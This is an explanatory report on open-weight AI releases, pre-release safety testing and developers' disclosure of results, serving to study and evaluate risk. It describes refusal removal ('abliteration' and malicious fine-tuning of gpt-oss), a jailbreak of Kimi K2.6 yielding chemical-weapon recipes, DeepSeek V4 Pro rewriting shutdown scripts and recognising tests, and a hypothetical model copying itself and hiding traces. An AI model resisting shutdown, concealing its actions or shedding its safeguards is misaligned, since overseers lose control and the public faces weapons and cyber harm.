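# Open release of frontier AI models and the claim that market pressure cuts safety testing short

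## Open-weight release and the claim that it is rushed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and software. The weights of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders can use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Some companies, the leading ones now Chinese, publish the weights of models that are within months of the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Critics say that competition pushes these companies to publish before they have tested enough, and that nobody can take back a published model.

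### What goes out with a release

A developer that opens its weights publishes the weight files, the code that runs them and a licence, but usually withholds the training data and training code. The press tends to call the result "open source". Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes that label as imprecise because of these omissions.

In its strict sense, "open source" means much more. Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software, requires the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers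 may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. Few well-known models meet the definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo and T5, all research models, met it, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The definition has no safety condition, so a model can meet it without any safety testing.

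An outsider who has only the weights can test the finished model for as long as they like, but cannot check what went into it.

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. Developers often sell hosted access to their own open models, and other companies, such as Fireworks and Together, run the same weights for customers. Each host decides what to filter. Some licences also restrict use, but the file still runs if the downloader ignores the licence.

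### What the developer gives up

Developers use two kinds of safeguards against misuse of a model. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, and downloaded copies include that change. Service-layer safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies.

A developer that runs its model as a service can detect misuse and respond to it. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer would not have seen their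 requests, and it would have had no accounts to close and no way to install a better filter.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but whoever downloads it can change the weights that encode that training. One method, "abliteration", removes the model's tendency to refuse. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

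A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps working on every machine that has a copy. The same is true of ordinary open-source software, where the problem is fairly manageable because a security hole hurts the people who run the software, so they want the patch. But someone who downloaded a model for its harmful abilities has no reason to install the fix.

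Few people dispute these facts. In July 2026 a large group of technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open models. The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same point in a post that Anthropic published three days later. They disagree about how much it matters. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that it matters a great deal. In Saxe's account, attackers who used closed models risked exposing their techniques and targets to defenders, and this risk held many of them back until a capable open-weight model removed it. On this view, releasing a model's weights means losing a deterrent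 as well as a way to catch attackers.

### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

OpenAI was the first to test a cautious release publicly. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the full version because it feared misuse. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters, then a larger one in May and one with 774 million in August. The complete model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). This approach, called staged release, widens access in steps and leaves time between them to look for problems. In August OpenAI warned that malicious use of the 774-million version could still change the plan. By then, VentureBeat reported, the company had spoken with five organisations that had already replicated GPT-2. OpenAI completed the sequence anyway, partly,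 it said, to give later developers a test case. Five replications in six months also raised the question of how much a developer gains by waiting when others can build the same thing.

Meta's Llama models followed in 2023. The original LLaMA leaked online, according to a press report listed among the resources for the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama but did not depend on it for long. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The release alarmed investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) state in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically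 valuable work.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. These were not OpenAI's most capable models. The larger one scores about 141 on the capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later as a closed model, scores 150, and an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July scores about 146.

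In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Its release prompted the open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), while the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 but initially withheld the weights for safety testing because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The weights were available for anyone to download by the end of September.

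### Who leads, and how far behind the frontier

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and the top model changes quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it within weeks, and GLM-5.3 then roughly matched Kimi K3 on the firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Developers are using these models too; Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

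Closed models are still ahead. In October 2026 they held the top eight places on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and around 7 points. On this measure the gap has not been closing lately, although it is much smaller than it once was. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open Llama model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a different benchmark, WeirdML.

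An open model can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open model's score on its release date and finding when a closed model first reached that score. By this method, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills, which a later section discusses.

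An ability that first appears in a closed model, behind the developer's filters, appears some months later in an open-weight model without those filters. This lag gives safety testers a short period in which they know roughly which abilities open-weight models will soon have.

### The claim, taken apart

The claim that open-weight releases are rushed packs together four statements:

1. Developers test open-weight models too little before they publish them.
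2. Competition is the reason.
3. Publication makes the resulting gap hard to repair.
4. Serious harm follows that would not have happened otherwise.

Any of these four claims can be true while another is false. Testing might be thin because good methods are scarce or because no law requires more, in which case reducing market pressure would not help much. A thinly tested model might also be harmless. People who argue about "rushed" releases often defend one claim and assume the other three.

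Many of them also have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open models. The letter's signatories include Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and many companies that host open models for a fee. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open weights, but Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists OpenAI as a later signatory of the letter defending them.

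The broadest evidence on thin testing comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four evaluation practices. One family met all four, and most met none. However, the paper itself proposed these practices, so a developer could have met none of them and still tested a good deal by older methods. The review also ends before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

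"Testing" here means both safety testing and security testing. Safety testing examines what a model may do or help someone do, such as planning a cyberattack or making a nerve agent. A test of hacking skill is therefore a safety test. Security testing checks whether someone can tamper with the model, whether it has hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and whether its output is insecure, such as code with exploitable flaws. Mindgard's work on Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, involved both. Its researchers interfered with the instructions that govern the model's replies until it stopped refusing requests, which is a security finding. The model then produced recipes for chemical weapons, which is a safety finding. A developer can do well on one kind of testing and badly on the other, so a report that a model "passed testing" means little unless the reader knows which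 kind was done.

Critics usually infer from the pace of releases that competition is cutting testing short. An October 2026 commentary from the Indian broadcaster NDTV does this, citing a Nikkei count of 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September and adding at least 10 to 12 launches or updates from American ones. But a count of releases does not show how long anyone tested, and the American figure includes closed models, so it cannot show that open releases are more rushed. Companies also respond to rivals differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks that summer while Chinese ones pressed on. The letter's signatories treat competition purely as a benefit and do not discuss its effect on testing. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, rejects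 mandatory approval because models would queue for testing and the United States would fall behind China, as Fortune (2026) reports. He partly concedes the critics' point by assuming that a company that waits for tests loses ground.

The signatories answer the concern about repair by saying that many teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both could be partly right. A corrected version can reach ordinary users quickly, especially through hosts that replace the old model with the new one. But it does not reach the people the critics worry about, who deliberately keep the old file.

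The statement about harm is the most contested, and much depends on the words "would not have happened otherwise". Researchers call this the marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. According to Princeton Engineering (2024), researchers who reviewed the evidence after a workshop organised with Stanford University found very little sign that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones or ordinary tools did. That was a fair reading of much weaker models, but it cannot settle the matter for those of 2026. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a different reason for doubt. He told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in a September report that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can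 download and modify it. Amodei is more worried about biological attacks, which might require only widely available materials and could take years to defend against. He does not claim to have established that open models as a class are more dangerous, and he wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to find out.

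## How an open-weight model is tested before release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it needs to know what the most dangerous person who downloads them could do, and whether that person could already do the same with another model. A full release test answers this in six steps:

1. Name the threats, including who the attackers are and what they can afford.
2. Measure what the model can do without service-layer safeguards.
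3. Train a copy of the model towards the worst case, as a hostile user might.
4. Compare the result with models that people can already get.
5. Decide whether to publish, hold back or widen access in steps.
6. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek have each described how they test open-weight models before release. Their accounts differ most on how hard testers should try to make the model dangerous and on what should stop a release.

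### Why testing the hosted chatbot is not enough

A hosted chatbot's filter may block a question about making a nerve agent before it reaches the model. A tester then learns that the filter works, but not how the model would have answered. People who download the model get it without that filter, so DeepSeek plans to switch off its service-layer protections when it tests models it may release for download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

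A model tested only with external guardrails can be much safer than the version a downloader runs. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek had released in August 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives results with and without external guardrails. When the model had a chance to prevent its own shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. These figures need some caution, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. When attackers adapted their prompts to get round the safeguards, safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points.

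With the filters switched off, refusal training still hides what a model can do. Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

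Refusal scores also depend heavily on how hard the tester tries to get a harmful answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine open and closed models on two safety benchmarks. All nine score between 98 and 99.8 percent on StrongREJECT, but on the adversarial part of FORTRESS they range from 36 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 96 percent for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek's model scored 98.6 percent on StrongREJECT, so a developer that reported only that result could have called it as safe as any model on the market. Neither benchmark measures what a model could do after someone had trained it to stop refusing.

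### Threats, attackers and bare capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from a dangerous level and a little extra training was unlikely to get it there. DeepSeek names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down a model.

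Testers also have to decide what kind of attacker to assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. The assumption determines how much testing follows. A developer that considers only amateurs typing questions has no reason to test a version of its model trained to be harmful, so its results will show less risk.

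Inkling, the larger of Thinking Machines' two models, has 975 billion parameters. The full version needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, which eight Nvidia B300 chips can supply, and a compressed version runs on four. Neither version will run on a laptop, but the attacker OpenAI imagines could afford the hardware, and anyone can use the model through a company that hosts it.

Once the threats have been named, testers measure the model. The technology journalist 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek asks three questions in each risk area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on a given release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that can but has no tendency to.

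Testing whether a model is inclined to help with deliberate misuse loses most of its value once the weights are public, since a user who wants a willing model can train one. Testing a model's inclinations still matters for loss of control, where the danger comes from what a model does without being asked.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss in August 2025, the month it released the models. Wallace and colleagues used a method they called malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a private copy of its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and then measures how dangerous it is. They used a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and did not publish the dangerous copies.

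The team first used reinforcement learning to reduce the model's refusals. In this method, a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The team rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. After only a short extra round of training with mild tuning, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

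The team then trained gpt-oss on biology. They gave the model a web browser during training because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public biology question sets and a set on tacit laboratory knowledge that OpenAI had made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Because the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, the team also used OpenAI's o3 model to insert errors into real laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

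For cybersecurity, the model worked in a computer terminal on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. The team trained it on school-level, college-level and uncategorised challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also used five simulated networks, where the model had to combine several steps into a complete operation.

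The comparison group had three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and one closed model, a version of o3 without refusals. The team added scores from human experts where it could. The table gives the biology results for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that textbooks leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
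| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Even after the targeted training, it did worse than the human experts at debugging protocols.

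The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy scored above the human experts. Without the extra training, testers would have recorded no ability in an area where the model outperformed specialists, at least on written questions.

The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3 in cybersecurity. The team also tried training it on worked examples and adding software to organise its attempts, but neither helped much.

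OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company had set for the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices real help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly moving the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

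The team maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the other open models. gpt-oss therefore probably added less than the table suggests, which makes the conclusion more cautious. But the conclusion dates from August 2025, and much stronger open and closed models have since replaced every model in the comparison. A developer in 2026 can reuse the method but can't rely on the result.

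### Inkling and the question of whether defences are ready

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. It previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, the same day and said it would release the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company released those weights on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

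Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published a day later, divides the release decision into two questions, whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready.

The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and did a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. The internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and more ordinary misuse. One set paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio, so that a model could not do well by refusing anything that looked suspicious.

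Each outside organisation tested a different area. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

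The testing also included versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling gave attackers no material help beyond what other open-weight models already offered. But it found that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that were disguised as role-play or phrased indirectly, and advised companies deploying Inkling to add their own filters.

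This is close to the comparison OpenAI made, but Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make a dangerous ability easier to use. The lab says this can happen even when a model is behind the frontier. Benchmark scores miss this kind of risk. Two models may perform equally well on chemistry questions, but if one is easier to adapt, more people will be able to use its dangerous abilities.

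The second question is whether everyone else is ready, which for Thinking Machines means having layers of defence. For example, organisations patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers build tools that let AI models strengthen defences at scale. Defenders need capable models to build these tools, but wider access also helps attackers. The company therefore wants to release models in stages, offering monitored access through its own service, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders before it publishes the weights. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because defenders gain little from practising on an outdated model. If defences improve, a developer can later publish a model it once held back.

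It is sensible to ask about readiness, but harder to test it. A laboratory can measure its own model, but it knows much less about how fast hospitals or water companies install patches, and Thinking Machines gives no figure for what counts as "ready". The company also gave readiness little weight in the Inkling releases. Neither model was at the frontier, so it decided mainly by comparing them with existing open models. Readiness would matter far more for an open model that was more capable than all the others, because there would be no similar open model to compare it with.

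### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. A year earlier, it had not mentioned any pre-release safety tests in the system card for its V3.2 model, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

The policy sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. DeepSeek does this separately for each of its four risk areas, and a model's place in general rankings does not count, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. The conditions for publishing weights are these:

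- L1: the model is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model has passed the applicable safety assessment.
- L2: the model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier, which in practice means the best closed models. DeepSeek must analyse how close the risk comes to its red lines, apply its safeguards strictly, prefer those that still work after release, and consider releasing in stages.
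- L3: the model equals or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a margin of safety and it documents that margin internally.

A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The margin of safety is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after all the safeguards.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve publication of the weights of L2 and L3 models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need.

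Published accounts of the policy differ on which models DeepSeek must test without service-layer safeguards. TechNode reports that the test applies to every candidate for open release, while 程 lists it among the conditions for L2. TechNode's account makes more sense, since DeepSeek could hardly place a model in L1 without knowing what it can do without those safeguards.

DeepSeek gives separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, so it may allow a model on its website while keeping the weights private. Exame quotes the company as writing that the question is more often through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

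Suppose DeepSeek has a new model called Heron. The model and the scores below are invented, and a higher score means more dangerous capability.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Heron | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 74 | 48 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 52 | 54 | L3 |

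Heron's results are unremarkable in two areas, but its L3 result for loss of control is enough to block release of the weights unless DeepSeek can show a margin of safety. In a hypothetical case, testers find that Heron can copy itself to another computer and hide the traces, but almost never tries to. Some committee members argue that this leaves a comfortable margin, while others reply that someone who downloaded the weights could train it to do so.

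DeepSeek may publish Heron if the first group wins, the committee documents the margin, and Heron also meets the L2 conditions for cyberattacks. If the second group wins, the company can delay the release, substitute another version or limit the dangerous abilities, the options Inc. Russia lists. It could still offer Heron on its own servers in the meantime if the separate hosting review allows it.

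The tiers are relative to other open models. If a rival published an open model next month that scored 72 on cyberattacks, Heron would drop to L1 in that area without becoming any safer. A later section discusses this problem.

An L1 rating means that stronger open models exist, but it is little evidence that a model is harmless. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open and closed models in every area it tested, so the model would be rated L1 in all of them if DeepSeek applied the new policy to it. But Concordia also found that the model could help users find and exploit software flaws, although it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model also beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks.

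DeepSeek's record-keeping rules are fairly demanding. For each identified harm, 程 reports, the company records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its source, and the marginal and cumulative contributions. It also promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, confirming that it has done the assessment, listing the risk areas covered, summarising the results and giving the reasons for the release.

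### Where these tests fall short

Every capability test result is a minimum, because the model may be able to do more than the test shows. Testers call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The zero on the Gryphon test is an extreme case, but too few attempts, poor tools or badly written instructions can also lower a score less visibly. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI did at least report methods that failed, including having several copies of the model vote on an answer. This lets readers judge how hard the team tried, though another team might still succeed.

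The tools around a model also keep improving after release. Downloaded weights stay the same, but someone can later connect them to a better browser, a better set of hacking tools or a program that manages long tasks. To estimate what an existing open model could do with added tools, Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that Perplexity appeared to have built by adding browsing to DeepSeek's R1. A developer can repeat the tests when better tools appear, but after an open release it can only warn people about bad results.

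Thresholds are another weak point. DeepSeek documents its margin of safety internally, so outsiders will see the conclusion and perhaps the reasons, but may never learn how wide the margin was. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. That may be the best anyone can do for now, because nobody knows exactly how much help with a virus is too much. But a committee under pressure to ship can change a threshold that only its members have seen, and no one outside the company would notice. OpenAI's "High" and Thinking Machines' "material" risk also leave a lot of room for judgement, although OpenAI published its definition before it tested gpt-oss.

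All three developers made the release decision themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is internal. Thinking Machines had outsiders test Inkling but made the decision itself. DeepSeek's committee includes members of the product team, who presumably have an interest in seeing the model released. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary safety commitments that conflict with their commercial interests.

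Outside testing helps if it is early and thorough enough. Concordia AI designed and interpreted its own tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no right to change or veto the findings. These are good terms, but it published the results in late November, more than three months after the release. It also reached the model only through an API (the programming interface for a hosted model), so it did not fine-tune the weights as an attacker could. Concordia AI has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Tencent's timing was better, as Báo Mới reports that two outside companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, assessed its Hy4 model before Tencent published the weights.

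### What would count as adequate

The general ingredients of good testing are not controversial. A framework document that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lists qualified test teams, enough resources, suitable and rigorous tests, independent outside evaluators and proper records. These apply equally to a closed model. For open weights the standard has to be stricter, because the developer gets no second attempt. A reader can call the testing of a powerful open-weight model adequate if the developer has done the following:

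1. Before testing, it wrote down the harms it was looking for and the attacker it had in mind, with a skill level and a budget. OpenAI's description of its attacker is specific enough to argue with.
2. It tested the bare weights, without service-layer safeguards, and also a copy that no longer refuses.
3. It trained a copy towards harm in each serious risk area, with tools and computing power to match the attacker it had described, and reported which methods failed.
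4. It compared the result with the strongest models available on the release date, giving each of them the same tools and removing their refusals too. It also judged the model against a fixed level of danger, so that a bad model already in circulation could not excuse another one.
5. It set the result that would stop publication before it saw any scores, left some room for better tools later, and gave the power to stop the release to someone who does not answer for the launch.
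6. Outside testers had access to the weights, or at least to fine-tuning, before publication, and were free to publish what they found.
7. It published the methods, results, uncertainties and reasons along with the weights, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

A small model does not need the full programme if it falls far behind existing open models in every risk area, even with its refusals removed. Its developer can reasonably skip the expensive training towards harm and publish the comparison that justified skipping it. This becomes harder to justify the closer a model comes to the best open models in any one area, and a developer that expects its model to lead in cyber skills should plan for the full programme before setting a release date.

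## What developers have disclosed about their testing

Developers do most of their safety testing in private, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish. When a company publishes nothing, critics tend to call its model untested. They may be right, but the company could also have run the tests and kept the results private. Critics also fault companies that do publish, either because their tests were too weak to find much or because they released the model despite a bad result.

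Failing to test, failing to publish results and testing inadequately are separate problems that call for different remedies. A disclosure rule would fix the problem of a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing, but it would do much less about one that publishes a long report on easy tests. Most of the evidence concerns publication, because outsiders can look that up.

### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

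In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Only nine of those 31 had a published result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

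Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a specific result about that model, either a number or a substantive finding. The result could concern harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. General statements did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests, but this doesn't show how any particular model performed.

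The 31 models with a result and the 813 without any disclosure add up to 844, which leaves 13 models unaccounted for. News accounts of the review do not explain the gap. The companies may have written something about safety for these models without giving a result, but that is a guess.

The 3.6 percent figure probably understates how much companies disclose about their strongest models. SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in six sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest is counted as disclosing results for one release in six, although the five smaller models are probably less dangerous. The total also includes 116 research models and 741 product models, and it goes back to 2021, when models could do far less. Counting each version separately is still defensible, because a smaller or retrained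 version can behave differently from the flagship. But SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, since companies name and count their versions differently.

It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding matters more for the argument about open weights, and it does not depend on how anyone counts versions. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has since partly filled the gap, though only after the model's release.

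The review is weaker evidence about open-weight release than its headline number might suggest, because the 857 models include both open and closed ones and the news accounts give no separate figure for each. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but a count that included every small or updated version would probably find gaps there too. Baptista points out in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the review assesses public disclosure, not internal testing. It is therefore good evidence that companies did not publish results, but no evidence that they skipped the tests.

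### Grades for American, European and Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rougher comparison across countries. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and news reports up to 3 June, and a survey that five of the companies answered.

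One of the six areas, risk assessment, deals directly with testing. It covers dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard testers tried to draw those capabilities out, trials with human participants, outside testing before release, independent review of the company's evaluations, and rewards for people who report safety flaws.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
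|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The four companies with an F for risk assessment all publish open-weight models, as critics of open release would predict. But three of them are Chinese, so the table cannot separate the effect of openness from that of different rules and disclosure habits. The fourth, Mistral, is French, so the problem is not confined to China. Mistral had the lowest overall score of the nine companies and had published no safety framework, a document setting out the risks a company tracks and what it will do about them.

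A company with an F here may still have tested its models. The reviewers found "little to no substance to assess" at the bottom of the table, so a company that tested in secret would get much the same grade as one that did no testing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it cannot verify them. The survey gave companies a chance to describe unpublished work, but of the four with an F, only Z.ai answered it. DeepSeek's grade predates the risk policy it published in December 2026.

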